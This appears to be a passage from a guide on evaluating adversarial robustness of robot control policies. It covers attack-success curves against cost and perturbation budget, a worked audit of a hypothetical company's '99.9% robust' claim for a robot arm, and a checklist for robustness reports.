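Reporting how often attacks succeed at several budgets helps developers choose between defences. Suppose attacks on defence A succeed 5% of the time with a budget of $100 and 90% of the time with $10,000, while attacks on defence B succeed 30% and 35% of the time at the same budgets. If the tester reports only the $10,000 results, B looks much better, and it is the better choice against well-funded attackers. But a developer who mainly expects attackers with $100 to spend should prefer A.

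Such a curve gives the success rate of the best attack found so far at each level of effort, so a better method can raise it. The measure of effort should include people's time as well as computing and queries. The tester should report the effort needed to find an attack separately from the effort needed to reuse it.

A second curve should plot the attack's success rate against the perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues advise extending it until the attack always succeeds. The extended curve shows how the policy behaves just beyond the claimed limit. A curve that stops rising too early is one sign of a faulty attack.

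### Auditing a claim of "99.9% robust"

Imagine that a company selling a robot arm publishes this statement:

> Our policy is 99.9% robust. It succeeded in 2,997 of 3,000 trials with camera noise, blur, poor lighting and adversarial attacks. The attacker had the policy's weights. Even perturbations eight times larger did no more damage. We have improved the policy further since these tests.

A claim of "99.9% robust" has no meaning until the company names the disturbances and defines success. Here the figure appears to be the share of trials in which the arm completed its task. The company also omits the success rate without disturbances, so a reader cannot tell how much the disturbances affected it.

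The figure "2,997 of 3,000 trials" combines two kinds of test. An auditor who asks for the records finds that 2,900 trials used natural disturbances and 100 used an attack, and that all three failures occurred under attack. The failure rate under attack was 3%, which is 30 times the overall rate of 0.1%. With only 100 attack trials, the true rate for this attack could be as high as 7.6% at 95% confidence, and a better attack could raise it.

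If the 2,900 natural trials were independent, the absence of failures would put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. But the company ran 29 scenes 100 times each. If the scene largely determines the result, the bound is closer to 10%.

A claim of robustness to "camera noise, blur, poor lighting" doesn't specify how strong each disturbance is or how often it occurs. The company making it also needs to show that it chose these settings before seeing any results. The claim doesn't cover other natural disturbances, such as a slippery bottle or late commands.

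The "adversarial attacks" were a single one-step gradient attack, which the company had also used in training. The test included no query attack, no transfer attack and no adversary trained over whole episodes. It also had no control using random perturbations of the same size, so nobody can tell whether the attacker's choice of perturbation contributed to the three failures.

The statement "The attacker had the policy's weights" is true, but it omits that the attacker did not know about part of the defence. In normal use, a filter cleans each image before the policy receives it. The company calculated the attack without this filter and then tested it with the filter switched on.

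It is a warning sign if perturbations eight times larger did no more damage. An attacker allowed larger perturbations can still use the smaller ones, and would normally be able to do much more damage. The attack used in the test probably got stuck or followed a misleading gradient.

When a company says it has improved a policy since testing it, the test results apply to a version it no longer sells. The new version may be better, but it needs its own tests.

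The records support a much narrower statement: "The previous version did not fail in any of 2,900 trials across 29 scenes with the listed disturbances. It failed in 3 of 100 trials under a one-step attack that did not account for its image filter. We have not tested it against an adaptive attack."

A checklist helps to catch omissions like these, though Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence could satisfy every item on theirs. A report on robustness should include:

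- the exact version of the policy and its filters, with its performance when undisturbed
- the distribution of natural disturbances, the number of independent scenes and trials, the failures, and a confidence interval
- the sampling rule and the range of weights, if the tester used importance sampling
- the threat model, including what the attacker knew about the defence
- every attack tried, with its settings, its cost and the point at which the search stopped
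- the damage from the best attack on each case, next to random and matched controls
- curves of attack success against cost and against perturbation budget
- any warning signs of misleading gradients, and how the tester followed them up
- code, and either weights or access to the policy, so that others can try to break it
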